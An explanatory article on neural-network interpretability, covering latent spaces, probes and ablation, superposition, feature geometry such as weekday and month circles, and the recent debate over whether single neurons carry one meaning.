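# Interpreting latent representations in neural networks, and training losses that make them easier to interpret

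## What a latent representation is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and produces another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. It does this in steps called layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous layer's list. The lists between the input and the output are the network's latent representations. Training determines what the numbers in them stand for, and nobody chooses this beforehand. People who want to know how a network arrives at its outputs can either work out what the numbers mean after training or change the training so that the numbers are easier to interpret.

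A typical layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W a table of weights, b a list of offsets and σ a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result h is the latent vector for that input. A list of two numbers marks a point in a plane and a list of 768 marks a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so the set of all vectors a layer can produce goes by the name of latent space. In a plain stack of layers, the later ones receive h and nothing else. Whatever h fails to carry is lost to them.

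### A network that compresses colours

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a latent vector, and its decoder turns that vector back into a copy of the input. Without some constraint, the network could just pass the input through unchanged. The usual constraint is a bottleneck, which means the latent vector has fewer numbers than the input.

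Take a colour given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and squeeze it into two numbers. To keep the arithmetic within reach of a pencil, let the encoder be a single layer with no offsets and no nonlinear function. The weights here are invented:

z₁ = 4r − 2g + 3b

z₂ = 3r + 2g − 4b

| Colour | Input (r, g, b) | Latent vector (z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Orange | (1, 0.5, 0) | (3, 4) |
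| Blue | (0, 0, 1) | (3, −4) |

A common way to compare latent vectors is cosine similarity, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths. It comes to 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. All three vectors in the table have length 5, so:

- red and orange: (4·3 + 3·4) / 25 = 0.96
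- red and blue: (4·3 − 3·4) / 25 = 0
- orange and blue: (3·3 − 4·4) / 25 = −0.28

The same calculation on the raw inputs gives 0.89, 0 and 0. The encoder has moved red and orange closer together and orange and blue further apart.

The decoder receives (3, 4) and should output a colour near (1, 0.5, 0). It needs a hidden layer of its own, because a purely linear decoder could not do this. Even then, it cannot reconstruct every colour. Black, (0, 0, 0), and a bright spring green, (0.08, 1, 0.56), both map to the latent vector (0, 0), so the decoder must return the same colour for both. An autoencoder trained on pictures of sunsets could still score very well, because such a green would hardly ever appear in them. The information a latent space keeps depends on the training data and the training objective.

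In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained colour autoencoders with three inputs, four or five latent numbers and three outputs. Image generators contain much larger autoencoders. These are often variational, meaning that they encode an input as a probability distribution rather than a point. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) found that the autoencoder in the image generator FLUX encodes plain colours in a three-dimensional part of its latent space.

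### Wide layers in transformers

The networks that people now most want to interpret are transformers, the design behind current language models, and their hidden layers are wide. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with one vector per token. Each layer then adds something to that vector. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, a layer performs two additions:

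h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Every step adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream.

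The MLP temporarily widens the vector, usually by a factor of four according to the course notes *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024). For example, it expands a residual stream of 768 numbers to 3,072, then shrinks the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 coordinates is an MLP neuron. A neuron has a fixed pattern of incoming weights and takes a large value when the residual stream matches that pattern. That value scales a fixed vector, which the MLP adds to the stream.

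Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces more than nine million residual-stream numbers. David Bau, who studies the internals of networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists have the reverse problem. Studying a handful of living neurons can take five years, whereas anyone can record billions of signals from an artificial network in minutes, and the hard part is making sense of them.

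A bottleneck layer can keep only some of the information in its input, while a wide layer can also hold information that no later layer uses.

### Training, and what an extra loss term does

Training starts from random weights and a task loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its job. For the colour autoencoder the natural choice is squared error. If orange comes back as (0.9, 0.6, 0.1), the loss for that colour is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.03. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight w, how much the loss L would change if w changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

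w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Millions of repetitions later, the loss is low.

The task loss depends on outputs alone. Two networks that produce identical outputs get identical scores, even if one has a tidy latent space and the other a hopeless tangle. To make training favour the tidy one, researchers add a second term:

L = L_task + λ · L_reg

The regulariser L_reg is a number that gets smaller as the latent vectors get closer to having a desired property. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much task performance can fall in exchange for a given improvement in that property.

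Suppose the regulariser is the sum of the absolute values of the latent coordinates, which favours vectors with zeros in them. All three vectors in the colour table have a penalty of 7. Suppose also that those weights reach an average task loss of 0.01, and that some other set of weights would lower the average penalty to 5 but raise the task loss to 0.03. With λ = 0.001, the total loss is 0.017 for the original weights and 0.035 for the alternative, so the original weights are better. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.71 and 0.53, so the alternative is better. The two totals are equal when λ = 0.01.

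A regulariser has to be something a computer can calculate at every training step, and a computer can't calculate whether a person understands a vector. The formula therefore uses an interpretability proxy, such as the number of zeros. A larger λ makes training favour the proxy more strongly, but whatever the value of λ, only a separate test can show whether people understand the network any better.

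### Three things "interpreting" can mean

In his conversation with Mounk, Bau reduces the study of a network's internals to "what does it know, and what does it use?" For a latent vector, this means asking what information it holds and which of that information affects the output. A third question is what a person can predict once they have an explanation. The three questions need different tests, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another.

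The standard way to find out what information a latent vector holds is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from latent vectors while the network stays fixed. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where g turns the scores into probabilities. In the colour example, a probe that answers "blue" whenever z₂ is negative gets all three colours right. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that an image network's classes became easier to separate with each deeper layer.

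High accuracy means that the information is there in a form the probe can extract. Low accuracy may only mean that the probe is too weak, as Barez and colleagues point out, although Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take it to mean the property is absent. A very flexible probe can learn patterns unrelated to the property. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies. If they are similar, the accuracy on the real labels is only weak evidence that the representation encodes the property.

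**What the network uses.** Here the usual method is ablation: remove part of a latent vector, run the rest of the network and see what changes. To remove a direction w from a vector h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If we remove the z₂ direction from the colour vectors, red becomes (4, 0), while orange and blue both become (3, 0). The decoder then returns the same colour for orange and blue, because it used z₂ to distinguish them.

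A latent representation can contain information that the network never uses. In the autoencoder example, we could add a fourth input, c, which records which of two cameras took the picture, and a third latent number, z₃ = c. The loss still scores only the three colour values, and c doesn't help reproduce them, so training pushes the decoder's weights on z₃ to zero. The loss then no longer depends on z₃, so the gradient for the encoder weights that produce z₃ is also zero, and training never removes the copy of c. A probe can therefore identify the camera with 100% accuracy, even though ablating z₃ doesn't change any reconstruction.

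Trained networks can hold information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of the networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with; when training began from random word vectors, both networks' figures fell to about 63%. In an artificial task where only the first letter of a string mattered, a probe could still tell, well above chance, whether a randomly placed letter c appeared later in the string. Networks with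 smaller hidden layers held less of this unneeded information, as one would expect if spare capacity is part of the cause.

Those were recurrent networks, an older design. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for a similar gap in six Pythia transformers at eight points in their training. From the earliest point, step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe read the target variable almost perfectly in every model. Xun then added the probe's direction to the residual stream, which should push the answer one way if later layers respond to that direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was no clearer than that of random directions. In four of the others, the answer moved the wrong way, and in one it moved as intended. This single-author preprint tested only the simplest possible edit at one site, and Xun does not claim that other edits would also fail. Still,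 the result is evidence against assuming that a direction good for reading a variable is also good for controlling it.

A network may still be using information even if an ablation leaves its performance intact. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example. Suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction changes h to (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a newly trained probe can recover y from the second copy, and any later layer that reads that copy is unaffected. In Jiang's small sequence models, which tracked quantities such as bracket nesting depth, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing equally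 many random directions reduced it by less than 3%, so most of their performance depended on representations that had looked unused.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same difficulty with directions that encode a text's language. After these directions were removed, a retrained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. An ablation result is therefore weak evidence unless a newly trained probe confirms that the information is gone and a comparison with random directions shows that the damage is specific. Even then, the information may remain in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

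The two encoder equations above completely explain the colour encoder, and anyone can use them to predict the latent vector of a new colour. A similar listing for Pythia-160M would contain 162 million weights, and although it would be just as complete, it wouldn't help a person predict the network's behaviour. The direct test of whether an explanation helps is to give it to one group of people and not to another, then compare how well the two groups predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

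Methods that look good by other measures can do badly on such tests. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 test by Karvonen and colleagues that used AI agents instead of human readers. Some agents had tools that turn a language model's latent vectors into text, while others had only transcripts of the model's output. The agents with the tools were no better than the others at predicting what the model would do in altered situations.

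## Why the coordinates of a latent space need not mean anything

The coordinates that the computer stores for a latent vector may not mean anything individually. In many layers, nothing in training favors one set of coordinates over another. A layer may also have to record more properties than it has coordinates.

### The rotation problem

Take an autoencoder whose encoder multiplies the input x by a table of weights E and whose decoder multiplies the result by another table, D. The output is x̂ = DEx. Now choose any matrix R that has an inverse R⁻¹, such as a rotation, and replace E with RE and D with DR⁻¹. The new output is

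x̂ = (DR⁻¹)(RE)x = D(R⁻¹R)Ex = DEx

The outputs and the task loss stay the same, but the latent vectors change. This also holds for a nonlinear decoder if its first step multiplies the latent vector by a weight matrix, because that matrix can absorb R⁻¹.

Suppose an autoencoder handles only mixtures of red and blue, and its two latent coordinates are simply the amounts r and b. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

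z₁ = (r − b)/√2

z₂ = (r + b)/√2

A 45-degree rotation moves pure red from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and pure blue from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). The first coordinate was the amount of red, r. It becomes z₁ = 0.71r − 0.71b, where b is the amount of blue, so it is zero for black, dark purple and bright purple. This z₁ can still be read as a comparison of red with blue. A 20-degree rotation would give 0.94r − 0.34b, which is harder to interpret, and a rotation in 768 dimensions can mix a little of every coordinate into every other.

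Rotations preserve angles and therefore cosine similarities, but other choices of R can change them. In the colour encoder of the previous section, red and blue had the latent vectors (4, 3) and (3, −4). If the encoder multiplies z₂ by 10 and the decoder divides it by 10, the vectors become (4, 30) and (3, −40). Their cosine similarity drops from 0 to −0.98, so red and blue now look like opposites, although the network's outputs are identical.

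In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. They say that the embedding space has no privileged basis, meaning no favoured set of axes, and they say the same of a transformer's residual stream. An extra loss term can make some axes preferable to others. One such term, the sum of absolute values, is 5 for the vector (5, 0) and 7 for (4, 3), even though a rotation turns one into the other. The same freedom to choose axes underlies a theorem that unlabelled data alone cannot identify a disentangled representation, which is discussed further with the losses that make latent variables statistically independent.

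### How a nonlinearity favours some axes

The hidden layer of an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, changes the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees first, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so later weights cannot in general undo a rotation before the ReLU. They can always undo only a reordering of the neurons or a rescaling of each one by a positive number.

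This encourages features to line up with neurons. If a neuron carries only the amount of red, ReLU can cut off everything below a certain redness, but if it carries a mixture of red and blue, the cut-off applies to the mixture. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for coordinates that are favoured in this way, and they stress that favoured axes encourage features to align with them but don't guarantee it. The next section covers how often real neurons carry a single meaning.

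### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

If the space is rotated so that the first of two random directions lies along an axis, the cosine between them is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The standard deviation is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.036 in 768 and 0.016 in 4,096, the width of the residual stream in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Two random directions in that model's latent space are typically within about a degree of perpendicular.

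The chance that two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine beyond ±ε is less than 2·exp(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so N can reach roughly exp(dε²/4) before we should expect one pair to exceed the limit. For d = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions with a limit of 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with a limit of 0.2. Choosing directions at random doesn't fit in as many as possible, so the true maximum is higher.

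The overlaps are small, but they add up. If 100 other features are active at full strength along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a reading of one feature picks up noise with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. With 10,000 active features, the noise rises to 1.56, which is larger than the feature's own signal of 1. A network can therefore store many features this way only if few of them are active at once.

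### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show the whole trade-off. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The encoder squeezes them into m numbers, h = Wx, and the decoder uses the same weights in reverse:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of directions i and j, so it measures how much feature j leaks into the value read out for feature i. This leakage is called interference, and storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

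When Elhage and colleagues used two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.31), and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.81). If all five directions have length 1 and b is zero, the readings are as follows.

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
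|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) | (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31) | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5) | (1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0) | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0) | 1.69 |

A network that gave two features an axis each and dropped the other three would have an average error of 0.6 when one feature is active, because it would miss the feature three times out of five. The pentagon's error is only 0.19, because the ReLU removes the negative leaks. Without the ReLU, those leaks would add 1.31 and bring the error to 1.5, which is worse than dropping three features. This agrees with the general result that a purely linear network of this kind never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

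A negative offset can also remove the positive leaks. If the directions have a squared length of 1.45 and the offset b is −0.45, feature 1 at full strength comes back as exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but at half strength it comes back as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained pentagons in the experiment also had slightly negative offsets and directions whose lengths were not quite 1.

The last row of the table shows how packing can fail. Features 1 and 3 together produce a latent vector that points along feature 2, with length 0.62. Feature 2 alone, at a strength of 0.62, would produce the same vector, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. If all five features are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to (0, 0), which is also the latent vector for an empty input.

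Whether this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 10% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, and if each is active half the time, 84% do. In another five-feature run, where the features differed in importance, the network trained on dense inputs used its two dimensions for the two most important features and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

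One can also work out what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is direction i scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1/2.5, or two fifths. In larger networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at values such as a half (opposite pairs), two thirds (triangles) and three quarters (tetrahedra). Elhage and colleagues suspect that such tidy shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which analyses the same network with equally important features, also describes an intermediate phase in which the directions overlap and the network still leaves some features out.

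The pentagon can have any orientation, since (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW for every rotation R. In one orientation, the first latent coordinate responds to the five features with 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Every other orientation gives a different mixture. A rotation could in principle make the red and blue coordinates readable again, but no rotation can do this for the pentagon, because two axes cannot match five features. Superposition is therefore one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons.

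### Features as directions

If axes need not mean anything, directions still might. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a latent vector is approximately a sum of features, each with its own fixed direction:

h ≈ x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Word embeddings provide well-known evidence that features are stored as directions. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Another reason to expect directions is that the next layer can extract a feature stored this way with a single weighted sum.

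*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that many features are directions, from a strong version, that nearly all of them are. The essay describes the weak version as well supported and the strong one as speculative, because finding linear features, however many, gives little evidence about what else a network may contain.

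In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) look for features that no single direction can capture. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that are never active together. In their example, latitude and longitude are independent enough to count as two features. A point on a circle cannot be split this way, because its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, and knowing one narrows the other down to two values, however the circle is rotated.

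Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (second models trained to decompose latent vectors) and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In early layers, they moved the day to another position on its circle and replaced the rest of the day token's latent vector with an average. This changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole latent vector from a question about the other day, so the circle carries information that these models use. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly.

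These circles are a mild exception to the hypothesis. Each lies in a plane, so the latent vector can still be a sum of features, some of which need two dimensions instead of one. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

### Where the circles come from

Features in the toy model occur independently of one another, so it does not predict that the directions for months will form a circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on real word statistics. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text, and the network compressed this list into, for instance, 1,000 numbers. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the learned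 directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

Interference can help such a network. Having "December" in the input raises the output for "Christmas", which is usually correct because the two words often appear together. The autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" very badly when that was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. This arrangement was most common with narrow latent layers and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the layer got wider, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared.

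A map or a circle can also appear because the network uses it to calculate. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one American city to another. No two cities appeared together more often than chance, yet a probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on. When the researchers kept only the latent directions that encoded coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22%. A circle on a plot therefore does not show whether the network calculates with it or has merely learned which words occur together.

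In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied part of the latent vector from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model answered February. Copying in the other direction made an addition prompt produce 14. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. The model also represents the sums with a circular code, but its periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 12. These results are consistent with the finding of Engels and colleagues that the circle supplies the starting day or month, but they rule out the idea that the model reaches its answer by moving around that circle.

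### Points between the days

A circle drawn through the seven weekday vectors also contains infinitely many points between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's vector slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that these points might represent times of day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that the curve through the weekday vectors in Llama 3.1 8B closely matches the curve that the model's output probabilities trace.

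In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested what lies between the days on the ring in the same model. Stating a clock time moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model does encode the time of day, but outside the ring. When they moved the vector steadily around the ring in an early layer, the output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. The change was smoother near the output, which may explain the earlier results.

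Their study covers a single ring, and weekdays are discrete, so continuous quantities may behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that a model's descriptions of colours and temperatures change smoothly as one moves along the corresponding curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model counts the characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. The model represents the count as a position on a curve that ripples through a small number of dimensions. This is a compromise between a short straight line, where neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would use too many dimensions. A straight line between two points on such a curve leaves the curve, so moving the latent vector in a fixed direction can produce a vector that doesn't represent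 any count.

### What a full list of features would leave out

One proposal for AI safety is to make a complete list of a network's features, with a label and a direction or curve for each, and check every entry for danger. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that this would work only if nearly all features are directions and people can understand each of them in isolation, and it casts doubt on both assumptions.

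Some of what a network has learned may have no direction of its own. For example, a network could move a chess knight correctly by combining many circuits and rules of thumb, without storing the rule for how knights move anywhere. Other variables may have a direction but no meaning outside the calculation, like a loop counter in a program. Labelling a feature can also leave much unexplained. Saying that a network recognises Arabic with its Arabic feature leaves open whether it uses anything beyond the letters of the alphabet. A longer list of features doesn't always explain more either. Six features are enough to describe three colours and three shapes, but a large enough catalogue might list all nine coloured shapes and miss how the network combines colour with shape. The essay is by someone who works on extracting features and thinks the weaker hypothesis is enough to make that worthwhile.

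Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that the part sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct lies in interactions, such as the difference between "surprise" next to "birthday" and "surprise" next to "diagnosis". He trained an add-on to predict this part for one sparse autoencoder, in a language model with three billion weights. The add-on reduced the error by 23%, but linear terms made up 95.5% of the correction, so the experiment is only weak evidence for interactions.

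Superposition also creates connections between features that would otherwise be unconnected. In the pentagon, the weights connect feature 1 to feature 2 with a strength of 0.31 only because two dimensions are too few for five features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such connections a central obstacle to explaining a whole network instead of its response to one input. Someone who listed every feature and connection would still have to work out which connections do anything.

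The list's entry for months is correct but can still mislead. A reader who knew only about the circle would expect Llama-3.1-8B to handle the end of the year as well as the middle, because turning around a circle is equally easy at every point. When Feucht and colleagues asked it about intervals of up to a year, it answered 82% of the questions correctly, and most of its mistakes were on questions that ran past December.

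## Whether single neurons carry one meaning

The nonlinear function in an MLP layer encourages features to line up with neurons, but only measurements can show how often they do. If most neurons carried one meaning each, people could read a layer one neuron at a time, without first training another model to find directions in it. Much of the field had given up on this approach by 2023. In October 2026, a researcher who had supplied some of the evidence against it argued that he and others had misread that evidence.

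### Cats, cars and two audits

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues showed that one neuron, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic. They also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of neurons that detected dogs, apparently where it would cause little interference.

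Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two studies from 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable, or roughly 5,200 out of 307,200.

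Superposition is one possible explanation for why a single neuron can carry several meanings. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea for general readers. If a network spreads each feature over several neurons, single neurons are the wrong units to interpret, so many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders.

### The V shape

Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, looked again at the pictures that activate 4e:55 and concluded that they share a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes lower the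 neuron's activation.

Any two things have something in common, so cats and cars alone would be weak evidence that the neuron detects V shapes. The pool tables and bullet trains are better evidence, because they fit "V shapes" but not "cats and cars". But "V shapes" may not be a full description. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

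Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to others that resemble it, and then to things that resemble those. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another case from the essay, a neuron that fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too.

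Under superposition, features can share a neuron merely because they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization, each new use of a neuron is related to an earlier one. It can be hard to tell from a trained neuron which explanation is right, because a long enough chain of small steps could connect almost any two things. Watching the neuron develop during training is more informative. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, their new uses were reasonable extensions of earlier ones. He also now says that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

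He then trained InceptionV1 with later architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. When he repeated this over a 300-fold range of network sizes, the small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. A shortage of neurons therefore led to broader categories rather than unrelated things sharing a neuron. This is the essay's best evidence against superposition in neurons, but it comes from one family of image networks.

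### Counting poles

For language models, the essay offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. The audit counts poles instead of neurons. Many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector h is the MLP's input, and g and u are the neuron's two vectors of incoming weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so SiLU(g·h) acts as a gate on u·h. If g·h = 3 and u·h = 2, the activation is 5.7. If u·h is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7. If g·h = −3 and u·h = 2, SiLU(g·h) is close to zero and the activation is only −0.28. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is the activation and w is a fixed vector. The two signs of a, called the neuron's poles, therefore push the stream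 in opposite directions.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. The share of neurons with a single job could be much lower, because a neuron's positive and negative sides count as separate poles. For example, a neuron that detected rivers when positive and legal disclaimers when negative would count as two poles with one job each.

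The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations turned out to predict that the next word was "boat". The auditing tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata thinks the exact score doesn't matter much, and neither do questions such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. He cares more about why things share a neuron.

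As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The model, the tools and the standard all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample that size is only about four percentage points. Because the neurons are the same as in 2023, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more generous standard or both.

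IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but found the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Both commented before Goodfire published its measurements on 10 November.

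### Predicting a neuron from its description

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid arguments about what counts as one concept by grouping a neuron's activations by their function in the network. To do this, they trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output. They call each group a mode, so a neuron that responds to two topics can still have a single mode if it plays the same role in the computation both times.

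Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. It splits each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In the first experiment, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts that activated most strongly for each token. Setting the rest to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in its top 3% or bottom 3%.

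They then found that most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a Colorado neuron had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Neurons with several important modes had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

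- A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put the guessed values in its place. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
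- A model used the description to write new text, and some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

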